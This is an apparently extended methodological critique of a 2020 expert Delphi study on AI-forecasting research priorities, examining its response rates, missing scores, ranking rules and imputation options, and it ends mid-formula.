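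Because panellists scored each item only once, we cannot know whether they would have moved closer together after seeing the averages or given the same scores a month later. The 2020 study allows only one of Dalkey's three indirect tests for value judgements, the test for arbitrary scatter, because testing for convergence requires a second round of scores and testing for repeatability requires a second panel. A topic's high average may reflect a stable consensus, or twelve or fewer quick judgements that happened to be high.

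A second scoring round might also have helped clarify the ambiguous items. Suppose one panellist gives long-term forecasting a 1 for feasibility and another gives it a 4. If the facilitators ask both for their reasons, they may find that the two had different time spans in mind, and can then split the item. Gordon and Helmer reworded their item on intelligent machines between rounds in much the same way.

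However, scoring only once avoided the main danger that Sackman saw in Delphi, the pull of the median. Panellists had not seen a median score, so they could not move their own scores towards it. The spread of scores therefore reflects their disagreement more fairly than the final spread in a classical study would have. The percentages and the order of the list may have affected the scores, but they are weaker cues than a median beside each item. Sackman might well have preferred this design, although he would still have objected to the choice of panel.

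There were also strong practical reasons to keep the study short. Only 32 people could be invited, and more than half of them did not take part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried about wearing out the rest. They advised researchers with no experience of questioning experts to practise on doctoral students, because AI experts are few and a tedious study might make them refuse the next one. Their own panel shrank from 15 to 12 between the open questions and the scoring. If each further round had kept the same 80 per cent, a second scoring round would have had about ten panellists and a third about eight. Long Delphi studies have had much worse losses, as Gordon and Helmer's automation panel did. When panellists drop out, a facilitator has to work out whether the averages changed because people changed their minds or because some of them left.

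One open round and a summary may well be enough to collect topics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defended the study partly on these grounds, calling it exploratory and the agenda a starting point. They also warned readers not to treat a low score as evidence that a question was unimportant, since at least one expert had thought each question worth proposing. This defence works better for the list than for the ranking, because the ranking depends on differences between scores that nobody had a chance to reconsider.

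A "real-time" Delphi would have given panellists some feedback without asking busy people to return for another round. The German institute IZT ran one in 2019 to help the CAIS research centre plan its future work on digitisation. *Real-time Delphi for the CAIS research incubator* explains that participants saw a chart of all the responses so far as soon as they had answered a closed question, and could change their answers until the survey closed. With a panel of twelve, the first people to answer would have seen an almost empty chart, and their scores would have had an outsized influence on everyone who came later. A more modest option would have been to ask panellists to score half a dozen items again a few weeks later, without showing them any averages. That would have taken each of them a few minutes and given at least a rough idea of how much a panellist's scores varied from one occasion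 to the next.

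## The second round: late answers and missing scores

The facilitators sent the scoring sheet only to the 15 people who had answered the open questions. It had space for an importance score and a feasibility score beside each of 38 questions and 29 methods. The facilitators had accidentally left off one of the 39 questions. A complete answer required 134 scores, which would take about 42 minutes at the pace Sackman recorded when he timed himself as a panellist. Gruetzemacher and colleagues let people leave blanks to encourage more of them to take part. Twelve people took part, and together they left more than a third of their scores blank.

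### When the answers arrived

In the first round, six of the 32 invited experts answered promptly. After five days the facilitators sent the others a reminder, and nine more answered. In the scoring round, five of the 15 panellists answered within five days, seven more answered after a reminder, and three never returned scores.

Late responses made up 60 per cent of the answers in the first round and 58 per cent in the second. Some of the late respondents would probably have answered without a reminder, but if the facilitators had closed the scoring after five days, they would have had five sets of scores instead of twelve.

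Late answers don't necessarily mean that panellists are reluctant to respond. In *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020) recorded response times in a Delphi study of 20 Dutch emergency physicians. Most delays occurred because panellists started late. They nearly always finished a questionnaire on the day they started it, and reminders often brought rapid answers. Each person's response times varied a lot, but the quick responders stayed quick.

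All 20 physicians answered all eight rounds and a final confirmation round. The researchers had a former chairman of the Dutch society of emergency physicians recruit the panel by phone, and in each round they sent panellists a text message and up to four reminders, and called them up to twice. A panel this committed is a poor guide to how many people an ordinary study will keep. Still, the pattern of delays looks more like busy people putting off a task than people objecting to it.

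### How many scores are missing

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the number of people who scored each item, so the gaps can be counted. For 37 of the questions, the importance counts add up to 327. Twelve people scoring 37 questions would have given 444 scores, so the missing share is

(444 − 327) / 444 = 117 / 444 ≈ 0.26.

The share for all 38 questions must be between 26 and 28 per cent, whatever the count for the remaining question (how well existing methods forecast technology). The same calculation gives the other rows below.

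| Scores | Given | Possible | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of 37 questions | 327 | 444 | 26% |
| Feasibility of 37 questions | 316 | 444 | 29% |
| Importance of 29 methods | 178 | 348 | 49% |
| Feasibility of 29 methods | 165 | 348 | 53% |
| Total | 986 | 1,584 | 38% |

Each of these questions had between seven and eleven importance scores, and each method had between two and nine.

A few people probably left most of the blanks in the list of questions. Suppose instead that all twelve panellists had skipped questions at random, each at the overall rate of 26 per cent. The number of raters per question would then have had a standard deviation of about

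√(12 × 0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 1.5.

The actual standard deviation of the number of raters per question was about 0.95, and 29 of the 37 questions had either eight or nine raters. Counts vary this little when some panellists answer nearly every question and others answer very few, because someone who always or never answers adds no variation between questions. For most questions, the panel was probably a core of about eight people, with occasional scores from the other four.

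The missing scores for methods are harder to interpret. No method had more than nine raters, so at least three panellists left each one blank, and the same three may have skipped the whole list. If so, the other nine left 83 of their 261 importance scores blank, or 32 per cent, which is not far above the rate for questions. But the number of raters also varied more from method to method than from question to question, so the methods themselves must have affected how many panellists scored them.

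Some of the published counts conflict. For hybrid methods, the results table has six importance scores and five feasibility scores, but the discussion gives the number of respondents as five and a footnote gives it as two. This matters because hybrid methods had the highest average importance of any method, at 4.52. The footnote must be wrong, because the median of two scores equals their mean, and the published median is 5. Six scores could fit, since four scores of 5, one of 4.1 and one of 3, for example, give the published mean, median and standard deviation.

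Some scores on the scale from 1 to 5 were decimals, such as 4.1. Nine people scored the importance of the question of how to model AI progress, and the median was 3.8, which with nine raters is a single score rather than an average of two. Some panellists probably treated the scale as continuous while others kept to whole numbers, but the tables may instead include some estimated values. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that they tried to deal with the missing scores and found their efforts insufficient, but they don't describe what they tried.

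### Why a panellist might leave a blank

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that they could not know why experts had skipped items, but the counts suggest there were several reasons.

Panellists may have left a score blank because they did not recognise a term, as probably happened with item response theory, or because they took a heading to be only a label rather than an item to score. The only other methods with two raters were "statistical forecasting techniques" and "judgmental forecasting techniques", the titles of the two main groups of methods. Most panellists apparently saw these as titles and moved on to the methods below them. The headings in the list of questions were themselves questions, and about as many people scored them as scored the questions below them.

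An average of two scores can be very misleading. The published mean and standard deviation show that one person gave statistical forecasting techniques a 5 for importance and the other gave them a 2. For feasibility, the two scores were 5 and 1. The 2 brought the group's importance score below average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this to the poor response, but a poor response does not lower an average by itself.

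Some panellists seem to have understood an item without having an opinion on its feasibility. No item had more feasibility scores than importance scores, and several had fewer. For instance, ten people scored the importance of the question about information hazards, but only eight scored its feasibility. Across both lists, panellists gave an importance score but left feasibility blank in at least 24 cases. Perhaps they found it easier to say that a problem mattered than to guess whether anyone could solve it.

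Fatigue is an obvious possible cause of the missing scores, because the sheet was so long. The first seven questions averaged 9.9 importance scores each and the other thirty averaged 8.6, so one or two people may have lost patience early. But if panellists had simply worked down the sheet until they got tired, the counts would never have risen again, and two questions near the end had ten raters each. Among the methods, the counts tended to rise down the list, from an average of 5.3 importance scores for the statistical methods at the top to eight for literature review, the last item. However, a tired panellist might also have skimmed the list for familiar items, which would leave the same gaps as skipping items because they were unfamiliar.

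The most damaging possibility is that panellists skipped the topics they thought unimportant. The average for a skipped topic would then come only from the people who valued it, and would be too high. If so, topics with fewer raters might have different averages. There is little sign of this among the questions. Those with seven or eight raters had an average importance of 3.80, compared with 3.76 for those with nine and 4.00 for those with ten or eleven, and the two highest-scoring questions had only eight raters each. The methods are slightly more worrying, since those with five raters averaged 3.81 and those with eight or nine averaged 3.52. This would happen if panellists mostly scored the methods they used and believed in, but the difference is small and involves only 15 methods.

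None of this can show what an individual blank means. Suppose that eight people give a topic a 4 and four people skip it. If those four thought it deserved a 2, the panel's real average is 3.3. If they had never heard of it, the average among people able to judge is still 4. The published figures and the spreadsheet would be identical in both cases, because a panellist who skips an item leaves the same blank for either reason.

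A "cannot judge" box beside each score would have separated some of these cases without forcing anyone to guess. The facilitators could also have emailed panellists about their missing scores. *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates* (Gargon, Crew and colleagues, 2019) describes DelphiManager, a program that lets researchers do this, but ordinary email would have been enough for twelve panellists.

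### Was the partial-answer rule worth it?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that getting scores from 80 per cent of the first-round panel justified the problems caused by missing scores, but they acknowledged that nobody could know how many would have answered under a stricter rule.

A rough comparison is still possible using the average number of importance scores, which was 8.8 per question and 6.1 per method. If the facilitators had insisted on complete sheets and nine of the twelve had agreed, they would have had slightly more scores per question and almost 50% more per method. The same nine people would also have scored every item, so a difference between two items' average scores could not have come from a difference in who rated them. If only six had agreed, the facilitators would have lost about a third of the scores for questions but hardly any for methods.

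Allowing blanks probably helped for the questions if requiring complete sheets would have driven away more than three people. For the methods, it seems to have lost more scores than it saved, unless a strict rule would have driven away half the panel. Counting scores makes the strict rule look better than it is, though, because some of the extra scores would have been guesses. Gordon and Helmer leaned towards letting panellists leave items blank for this reason.

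Gargon and colleagues reviewed 31 Delphi studies that chose core outcome sets, the minimum lists of results that every clinical trial in some area of medicine should report. Across these studies, 45 to 100 per cent of the people invited to the second round of voting completed it, and the rate was about 80 per cent or more in 25 of them. The 2020 study lost three of 15 people, so its completion rate of 80 per cent was quite ordinary.

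Gargon and colleagues found that the response rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items. If that applied to the 2020 study, halving its 67 items would have raised the response rate by about five points, or less than one person in a panel of 15. A shorter list would probably have done more to reduce blanks than to keep panellists, but Gargon and colleagues did not study blanks. They called their analysis exploratory, and studies with long lists may differ from those with short lists in other ways.

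Gargon and colleagues found no clear link between the number of rounds and the response rate, but they analysed only the second round of voting. Their results would not show any losses in a third or fourth round, so the finding does not establish that Gruetzemacher and colleagues could safely have added another round.

The order of questions may affect the response rate more than the number of questions does. In *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018) randomly gave health professionals one of two versions of a 68-item questionnaire about surgery for oesophageal cancer. Of those whose version began with outcomes that patients report, such as quality of life, 83 per cent returned it. Of those whose version began with clinical outcomes, 52 per cent returned it, rising to 65 per cent after a reminder. The order made no difference to the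 response rate among patients, who had already agreed to take part.

The order of the items also affected the scores. Professionals rated more of the clinical items essential when those items came last, and 20 of the 68 items qualified for the next round in only one of the two groups of professionals. Some of those disagreements must be due to chance, since the groups had only 40 and 31 people. Any order effect in the 2020 study would have influenced both the scores and which items were left blank.

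### Late answers as a stand-in for missing ones

Survey researchers sometimes use late responses to estimate what the people who never answered would have said. J. Scott Armstrong and Terry Overton set out this approach for postal surveys in 1977, assuming that people who need more prompting are more like those who never respond. If people who answer after a reminder score a topic lower than those who answer at once, a researcher can extend the trend and infer that the nonrespondents would have scored it lower still.

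Using late respondents to estimate how nonrespondents would have answered has a mixed record. It should work when both groups are reluctant for the same reasons and differ only in degree, but not when people are late because they are busy and absent because they think the study is pointless. The Dutch physicians put off starting and then finished in a day, so their lateness is weak evidence about people who refused.

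Nobody can try it on the 2020 study from the published tables, because they combine early and late scores. Even with the separate scores, comparisons of single items would be very imprecise. If five early and seven late panellists scored an item, and scores in both groups had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1/5 + 1/7) ≈ 0.59.

The groups' scores would have to differ by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by more where some of the twelve had left a blank. Comparing the groups across the whole sheet would be more useful, since it might show, for instance, that late panellists left more blanks or preferred statistical methods.

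One way to check whether late responders resemble nonrespondents does not require scores. All 17 experts who declined the invitation had published on AI forecasting, but five of the 15 panellists had not. If the resemblance holds, published researchers should have been more common among the nine panellists who answered the first round late than among the six who answered early. The facilitators presumably knew when each panellist had answered, but they did not report this comparison.

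Gruetzemacher and colleagues had better evidence about the three panellists who dropped out before the scoring, because those three had already answered the open questions. Their absence would matter less if they had proposed much the same topics as everyone else, but the paper does not describe comparing their topics with the rest of the panel's either.

### Inviting people back

Delphi researchers usually stop inviting people who miss a round. Boel, Navarro-Compan and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, tested whether this is necessary. Their Delphi asked 376 patients and experts to choose outcomes for trials in a form of inflammatory arthritis, and they randomly divided these participants into two groups. In one group, only people who had completed a round were invited to the next, while everyone in the other group was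 invited to all three rounds.

| Round | Only previous respondents invited (187 people) | Everyone invited (189 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 105 |
| 3 | 86 | 116 |

Under the strict policy, response rates rose from 65 per cent to 78 and then 91, because each round dropped the people least likely to answer. The share of the original group still taking part fell to 46 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the group where everyone was invited. The 80 per cent second-round response rate in the 2020 study also makes participation look higher than it was, since the twelve people who returned scores were only 38 per cent of the experts invited.

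The two groups chose nearly the same outcomes. The group with open invitations selected one that the other did not, and the four outcomes that most people put among their top six were the same in both. This is only limited reassurance that people who miss a round don't hold very different views, because the returners were a minority of their group. Based on Boel and colleagues' counts, 75 of the 116 final-round respondents had answered every round and 41 had missed at least one. If those 41 had scored an outcome half a point higher than the rest, the group's average would have risen by less than 0.2 on a nine-point scale.

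The same counts show that people who miss one round often return for a later one. In the group with open invitations, 79 people did not answer the first questionnaire, and 37 of them answered a later one.

The 17 experts who did not answer the 2020 study's open questions never received the scoring sheet. They might well have found scoring a finished list, especially with blanks allowed, easier than writing answers to four broad questions. They would probably have been harder to persuade to return than Boel and colleagues' participants, many of whom had volunteered. But if just four had agreed, there would have been 16 raters instead of 12, and all four would have been published researchers, of whom the panel had too few.

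## What the panel ranked highest

The question with the highest average importance was how to validate forecasts of AI progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues published averages for all 38 questions on the scoring sheet. The table below gives the top four, the bottom three and two from the middle with very different feasibility scores.

| Question | Importance (raters) | Feasibility (raters) |
|---|---|---|
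| How to validate forecasts | 4.62 (8) | 3.84 (8) |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 (8) | 3.34 (7) |
| Which targets matter for near-term decisions | 4.48 (11) | 3.83 (9) |
| Which performance metrics are most effective | 4.26 (7) | 3.54 (7) |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 (9) | 2.13 (9) |
| How to aggregate and report metrics | 4.09 (8) | 4.31 (8) |
| Whether to measure tasks or abilities | 3.22 (8) | 2.38 (8) |
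| How to develop a discipline for measuring AI progress | 3.00 (8) | 3.09 (8) |
| Whether there is a "minimum viable timeline" for planners | 3.00 (8) | 2.50 (8) |

Validation is a problem because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, and forecasters need to know much sooner which methods to trust. The panel's question mentioned using historical data and near-term progress, but both have drawbacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most old long-term forecasts were too imprecise to score, and they treat it as an open question whether near-term success is evidence of long-term success.

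The next two questions are about making forecasts useful, so the panel cared about more than accuracy. The fourteen questions after the top three all scored between 4.00 and 4.26, so their order could easily change if a few answers were different or a few of the missing answers were added.

Long-term forecasting had the lowest feasibility score, although seven of its nine raters gave it at least a 4 for importance. The low score is hard to interpret, partly because the time span was undefined and partly because the score could mean either that the question is hard to answer or that long-term forecasting is hard to do. A panellist who was sure that nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead might have given it a 1 for feasibility, even though they would have considered the question already answered.

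In their main text, Gruetzemacher and colleagues call validation the most important and most feasible question. In their table, however, validation ranked eighth for feasibility, and aggregating and reporting metrics ranked first. They may have meant that validation did best on the two scales together, which is true for several ways of combining them. In their appendix, they name the right question but give it a "relatively large margin" over the rest, although the runner-up, on what forecasters can learn from existing long-range techniques, scored 4.29, only 0.02 lower.

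### The methods

| Method | Importance (raters) | Feasibility (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 (6) | 3.78 (5) |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 (7) | 3.67 (6) |
| Aggregating into metrics for human comparison | 4.20 (5) | 3.60 (5) |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 (8) | 4.17 (7) |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 (6) | 4.40 (6) |
| Literature review | 3.88 (8) | 4.43 (7) |
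| Expert adjustment | 3.80 (5) | 4.60 (5) |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 (8) | 3.93 (7) |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 (9) | 4.38 (8) |
| Calibration training | 2.79 (7) | 3.98 (6) |

The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility, while the methods averaged 3.64 and 3.88. Panellists apparently thought the field had plenty of usable methods but too few answers.

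The panel rated statistical methods as more important than judgmental ones (an average of 3.88 against 3.49) but slightly less feasible (3.83 against 3.98). These averages exclude items that only two people scored. The importance ratings fit the split in the first round, but panellists had seen that split before they scored anything. Hybrid methods, which combine the two approaches, came first for importance, though only six people rated them. Expert adjustment, in which a person corrects a statistical model's output, came first for feasibility and is effectively a hybrid method too.

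It is surprising that forecasting tournaments scored low while validation scored high, because validation needs many precise forecasts with known outcomes, and tournaments produce them. Calibration training, in which forecasters practise matching their stated probabilities to how often things happen, scored lower still. Panellists may have thought that tournaments work only over short periods. Or they may have thought that tournaments were already well developed and didn't need priority, in which case they interpreted "importance" differently from any panellist who scored how useful each method is.

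### Combining importance with feasibility

Neither scale is enough to choose a project, since an important question that nobody can answer is a poor use of a year, and so is an easy one that hardly matters. One simple way to combine the scales is to multiply them. For validation this gives

4.62 × 3.84 ≈ 17.7,

and for informing decision makers it gives

4.54 × 3.34 ≈ 15.2.

Validation stays first, just ahead of aggregating and reporting metrics at 17.6. Informing decision makers falls from second to ninth. The effectiveness of long-term forecasting falls further, from joint twelfth to thirty-fifth out of 38. Among the methods, extrapolation rises from fifth to first, while hybrid methods drop from first to fifth.

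Other rules give other orders:

| Way of ranking | Validation | Informing decision makers | Near-term targets | Aggregating metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Average, with importance counted twice | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average, after adjusting each scale for its spread | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Plain average | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasibility only | 8 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

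The choice of ranking rule has little effect on validation's lead. In a weighted average, validation stays first as long as importance has at least 47 per cent of the weight. But the rank of "informing decision makers" depends almost entirely on the rule.

A plain average of the two scales gives feasibility more influence over the ranking than importance, because the questions' average scores vary more in feasibility. Across the 38 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.56 for feasibility and 0.42 for importance. Dividing each scale by its standard deviation removes this effect and moves informing decision makers from ninth to sixth. That is also a choice, since feasibility arguably should count for more if the questions really do differ more in feasibility.

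Multiplication makes sense when each factor is a defined quantity. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by an extra person or dollar into three factors: the good done by solving the whole problem, the share of it that a doubling of effort would solve, and how far one more person or dollar increases the existing effort. The units cancel, so the product is the good done per extra person or dollar. When the factors vary greatly, 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two extra points for every tenfold increase, and adds the scores, because log(*AB*) = log *A* + log *B*.

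The 2020 scores have no units, so a 4 for feasibility is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* makes this objection to a technique that ranks possible failures by multiplying ratings of severity, probability and detectability. The objection also applies to averages, including the published ones, because an average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. In this case, the choice between adding and multiplying hardly matters, because both put the same six questions on top in the same order, but the choice of weights matters much more.

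Researchers who set priorities in other fields have chosen quite different weights. In *Health research prioritization in Somalia*, the final score is the mean of importance and feasibility. *Delphi approach to prioritising research in cardiovascular and kidney disease* describes a ranking by mean scores for urgency, feasibility and impact, which leaves feasibility with a third of the weight. In *Research priorities for European paediatric emergency medicine*, the formula is

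(*A* + 2*B*) × *C*,

where *A* is how common a condition is, *B* is how serious it is and *C* is how feasible it is to study. Someone had to decide that seriousness counts double.

Chan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Determining essential priorities for future investigation*, plan to choose the weights for their criteria openly. Their protocol for a study of cancer treatment starts with equal weights for urgency, feasibility and affordability, then asks participants to set the weights themselves. Readers can then see whose values the result reflects, though it still isn't neutral.

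Another option is to require a minimum score on each scale. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of AI safety and security research by multiplying importance by tractability. They meant to list as most promising only areas that averaged at least 4 on both, though two of the fifteen they listed fall short on tractability. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues had used that cut-off, validation would have been excluded and only two questions would have passed: how to aggregate and report metrics, and how effective existing forecasting methods are.

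O'Brien and colleagues also listed important but difficult areas separately, since a funder with more money or patience might want them. Long-term forecasting would belong on such a list because its two scores differed by 1.97 points, the most of any question. O'Brien and colleagues also defined their scales more precisely, with tractability meaning that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no comparable definition, so one panellist may have been thinking of a doctoral project and another of a large institute.

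Li, Nasa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of clinical research priorities in Asian intensive care units (ERA-ICU)*, went further and split importance and feasibility into eight components each. Feasibility included cost, expertise and whether researchers could finish within three years. Scoring components like these might have shown why the panel thought long-term forecasting so infeasible. But Li and colleagues averaged the component scores, so a study that could never get ethics approval would lose only part of its feasibility score.

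### How wording affected the scores

General questions tended to score higher than specific ones for importance but lower for feasibility. Seven of the clusters had a scored heading with more specific questions beneath it. The headings averaged 4.05 for importance and 3.09 for feasibility, while the questions beneath them averaged 3.74 for importance and 3.30 for feasibility.

Some of this is to be expected. Answering a broad question means answering many of the narrow ones inside it, so it should be worth more and take more work. The broad questions' advantage in importance mostly disappears when the importance and feasibility scores are multiplied, with the headings averaging 12.5 and the specific questions 12.4.

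80,000 Hours warns of the opposite pattern: narrow problems look better than broad ones because people can pick out the most promising part. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole. The two patterns are compatible, since 80,000 Hours is comparing the return on extra effort. The panel's top question, validation, also outscored the broader heading it was listed under, long-term forecasting, on both scales.

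*Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys* (Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 32,000 observations and found that abstract or lengthy questions led to less extreme answers that varied less. That effect would pull the scores for general questions towards 3, but the panel's headings scored further from 3 than the specific questions did, so abstract wording alone can't explain the headings' advantage.

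Pairs of similar items show the problem more directly. The question about a new discipline for measuring AI progress scored 3.00, while the method "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" scored 4.20. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributed the gap to semantics, and they may be right, but the items also differ in substance. Founding a discipline is a much bigger undertaking than building a metric, and a panellist could reasonably want the metric without the discipline. Eight people scored the question and five scored the method, so some of the gap may come from who answered.

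Two questions about long-range forecasting differ even more, this time on feasibility. The question of how effective it can be scored 2.13, and the question of what the field can learn from existing techniques scored 4.29. Researchers could start on the second by reading existing work, whereas answering the first seems to require an overall judgment.

Wording mattered less for forecasting targets, which panellists scored highly in both lists. The question about near-term decisions scored 4.48, and the method of identifying clear targets scored 4.29. Together, the two scores are better evidence of a real priority than either alone.

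### From scores to an agenda

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that the research agenda drew on more than the scores. They wrote the concrete proposals using their own expertise and filled gaps they noticed. The agenda follows the order of the first-round clusters, so validation, the panel's top question, appears in the eighth section, under long-term forecasting.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also summarize the priorities differently in the abstract and the appendix. The abstract lists validation, making forecasts "action-guiding" and the quality of performance metrics, which roughly follows the importance scores. In the appendix, they reserved the word "priority" for recommendations they felt confident about, and applied it to validation, aggregating and reporting metrics, and the effectiveness of existing methods. Those three rank first, second and fourth when the scales are multiplied.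 The paper gives no rule for combining the scales, but its recommendations clearly give feasibility a good deal of weight.

Many of the proposals are much more specific than anything on the panel's list. One is to forecast scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset. Another is to run a Delphi study with doctoral students on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and compare the results. No panellist scored these proposals, though they may be good projects, and a high score for a broad question only weakly supports any one way of tackling it.

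Gruetzemacher and colleagues also changed some of the questions. They extended the one on modelling to include discontinuous progress (sudden jumps), which was not on the panel's list. They changed the question about aggregating metrics to one about aggregating "data and opinion". The panel had scored the aggregation of expert opinion separately, as a method, and rated its importance below average, at 3.34. The researchers also added topics they thought panellists might have overlooked, such as defining the terms used in forecasts and setting up councils to rule on disputed outcomes.

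In one case they openly doubted the panel, suggesting that its scores might undervalue expert judgement. They pointed out that Philip Tetlock, a leading forecasting researcher and longtime critic of expert predictions, now saw value in such predictions for AI. Their argument is reasonable, but it is not a finding of the Delphi study.

The advice to put literature reviews first was also their own. They recommended reviews to newcomers because a review needs few resources and little prior knowledge, and because, they said, the panel had scored it the most feasible method. In fact, expert adjustment scored 4.60 for feasibility and literature reviews 4.43. The mistake matters little, since reviews still scored very well and the practical reasons for recommending them don't depend on the ranking.

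They warn that a low score does not make a question unimportant, and this is clearest at the bottom of the table. The minimum viable timeline, such as a date by which strong AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, averaged 3.00, with a median of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.51. Scores of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 would give exactly those figures. If the actual scores were similar, about two panellists gave this question the highest possible rating, even though it tied for last place.

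## Averaging and imputing incomplete scores

Gruetzemacher and colleagues averaged the scores each topic received, so panellists who left a topic blank had no influence on its average. They found their efforts to deal with missing scores insufficient, and gave "selective scoring" as their reason for recommending so few topics.

Averaging the available scores doesn't require researchers to fill in any values, but taking the result as the panel's opinion assumes that the people who skipped a topic would have given it the same average score as those who rated it. How safe that assumption is depends on why the scores are missing.

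### Three ways for a score to go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases of missing data. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) still uses them to test methods for filling gaps in surveys.

A score is *missing completely at random* if the chance that it is blank does not depend on the panellist's opinions or anything else in the data. For example, one of the twelve panellists might have accidentally skipped a row of the spreadsheet.

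A score is *missing at random* if the chance of a blank depends only on things the researchers can observe. Despite the name, such blanks can follow a very regular pattern. Suppose the seven panellists who answered after a reminder were in a hurry and left more blanks, but those who skipped a question thought as highly of it as the late panellists who scored it. Because the facilitators know who was late, they could average the early and late scores separately, then combine the two averages using the group sizes, five and seven, as weights.

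A score is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is left blank depends on what the score would have been, even after accounting for everything the researchers can observe. For example, a panellist who considers prediction markets useless might leave them unscored.

In the first case, the published averages are less precise than they would have been with complete scores, but they are unbiased. In the second, they may be biased, but the researchers can correct them. In the third, the researchers can't correct them from the scores alone. Researchers also can't tell from the available scores whether a panel is in the second case or the third, because they would need the missing scores to do so.

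The second case is also hard to use here. According to *Multiple Imputation of Missing Complex Survey Data using SAS®*, it requires the blanks to depend only on fully observed variables. None of the 37 questions with a known number of raters had scores from all twelve panellists. The facilitators had complete information only about the panellists themselves, such as their sector, publications and when they answered, which may have little to do with why somebody skipped a question about benchmarks.

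Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides which outcomes researchers see. He thinks researchers make the assumption anyway because it yields a single number, and their colleagues and the public reward them for that.

### Strict and lenient raters

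Missing scores can distort a ranking even when no rater skips a topic out of dislike for it. For example, three raters might agree that topic X deserves one point more than topic Y but differ in how generously they score.

| Rater | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 |
| Middling | 4 | 3 |
| Lenient | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Now suppose the strict rater skips Y and the lenient rater skips X. X and Y are each left with scores of 3 and 4, so both average 3.5 even though every rater prefers X. The averages are equal because the missing scores are Y's lowest and X's highest.

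There is an old remedy. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed it for crop trials, in which not every treatment could be tried in every plot, and MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, apply it to panels whose members each assess only some of the items. The model is

score = item effect + rater effect + error.

The item effect is the score a topic would get from an average rater, the rater effect is how far a rater tends to score above or below the others, and the error is whatever remains. The researcher chooses the item and rater effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. Adding a point to every item effect and subtracting a point from every rater effect would fit equally well, so the researcher also requires the rater effects to average zero.

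Only the middling rater scored both topics, giving X one point more than Y, so the item effects differ by one point. The strict rater's 3 for X is one point below the middling rater's 4, and the lenient rater's 4 for Y is one point above the middling rater's 3. The rater effects are therefore −1 (strict), 0 (middling) and 1 (lenient). The item effects are 4 for X and 3 for Y, the same as the averages from the complete table.

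If the middling rater skips Y as well, the model can't correct the averages. X now has a 3 and a 4, and Y has only the lenient rater's 4, so the plain averages of 3.5 and 4 put the topics in the wrong order. Because nobody scored both topics, the scores fit perfectly whether Y deserves a 3 and its only rater is generous, or Y deserves a 5 and its only rater is harsh. MacKay and colleagues prove that, in general, the model has a unique solution only if a chain of shared items connects all the raters.

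The questions in the 2020 study pass this test. Each of the 37 questions whose number of raters is known had at least seven, so any two of them must have at least 7 + 7 − 12 = 2 raters in common. The methods might not pass, since two methods with five raters each could have no raters in common. The model could still connect the methods through the questions if panellists were about as strict with methods as with questions.

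The published tables contain averages and spreads but no individual scores, so it is hard to tell how much the adjustment would change the ranking. If one of eight raters scored everything a full point higher than the others did, that person would raise a question's average by 0.125. The fourteen questions after the top three are so close together that one such rater, scoring some of them and skipping others, could reorder a good part of the list. Skipped questions probably distorted the ranking less than they could have, because much the same eight people seem to have scored most of the questions.

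MacKay and colleagues tested the adjustment on simulated data, with 15 assessors, 3,000 items and a scale from 0 to 100. With only two assessors per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but two or three with Fisher's model. However, the simulated assessors' biases varied as widely as the items' true values, which left the model a lot to correct.

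Their other test used lightly altered data from a university's competition for research grants. Eleven assessors had graded 43 proposals, two assessors to each, and the ten with the highest simple averages had won. Using Fisher's model would have replaced four of the ten. It estimated that the most generous assessor graded about 35 points higher than the harshest, when the average grade was 67. Using MacKay and colleagues' own version, which also gives more weight to grades that assessors felt confident about, would have replaced five. But with only two assessors per proposal, so much uncertainty remained that only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten, and a formal comparison could not establish which method fit the data best.

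The model also assumes that a rater's strictness shifts every score by the same amount. But some people use the whole scale while others stay between 3 and 4, and a generous rater who has already given several topics a 5 can't score a better one higher. This limit may matter for validation, the top question, since six scores of 5, one of 4 and one of 3 would match its published average, median and spread.

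### The highest and lowest possible averages

Rather than assume anything about the blanks, a researcher can work out how far they could move each average. If *n* of the twelve panellists scored a topic and their average was *m*, the panel's complete average must lie between

(*nm* + 12 − *n*)/12 and (*nm* + 5(12 − *n*))/12,

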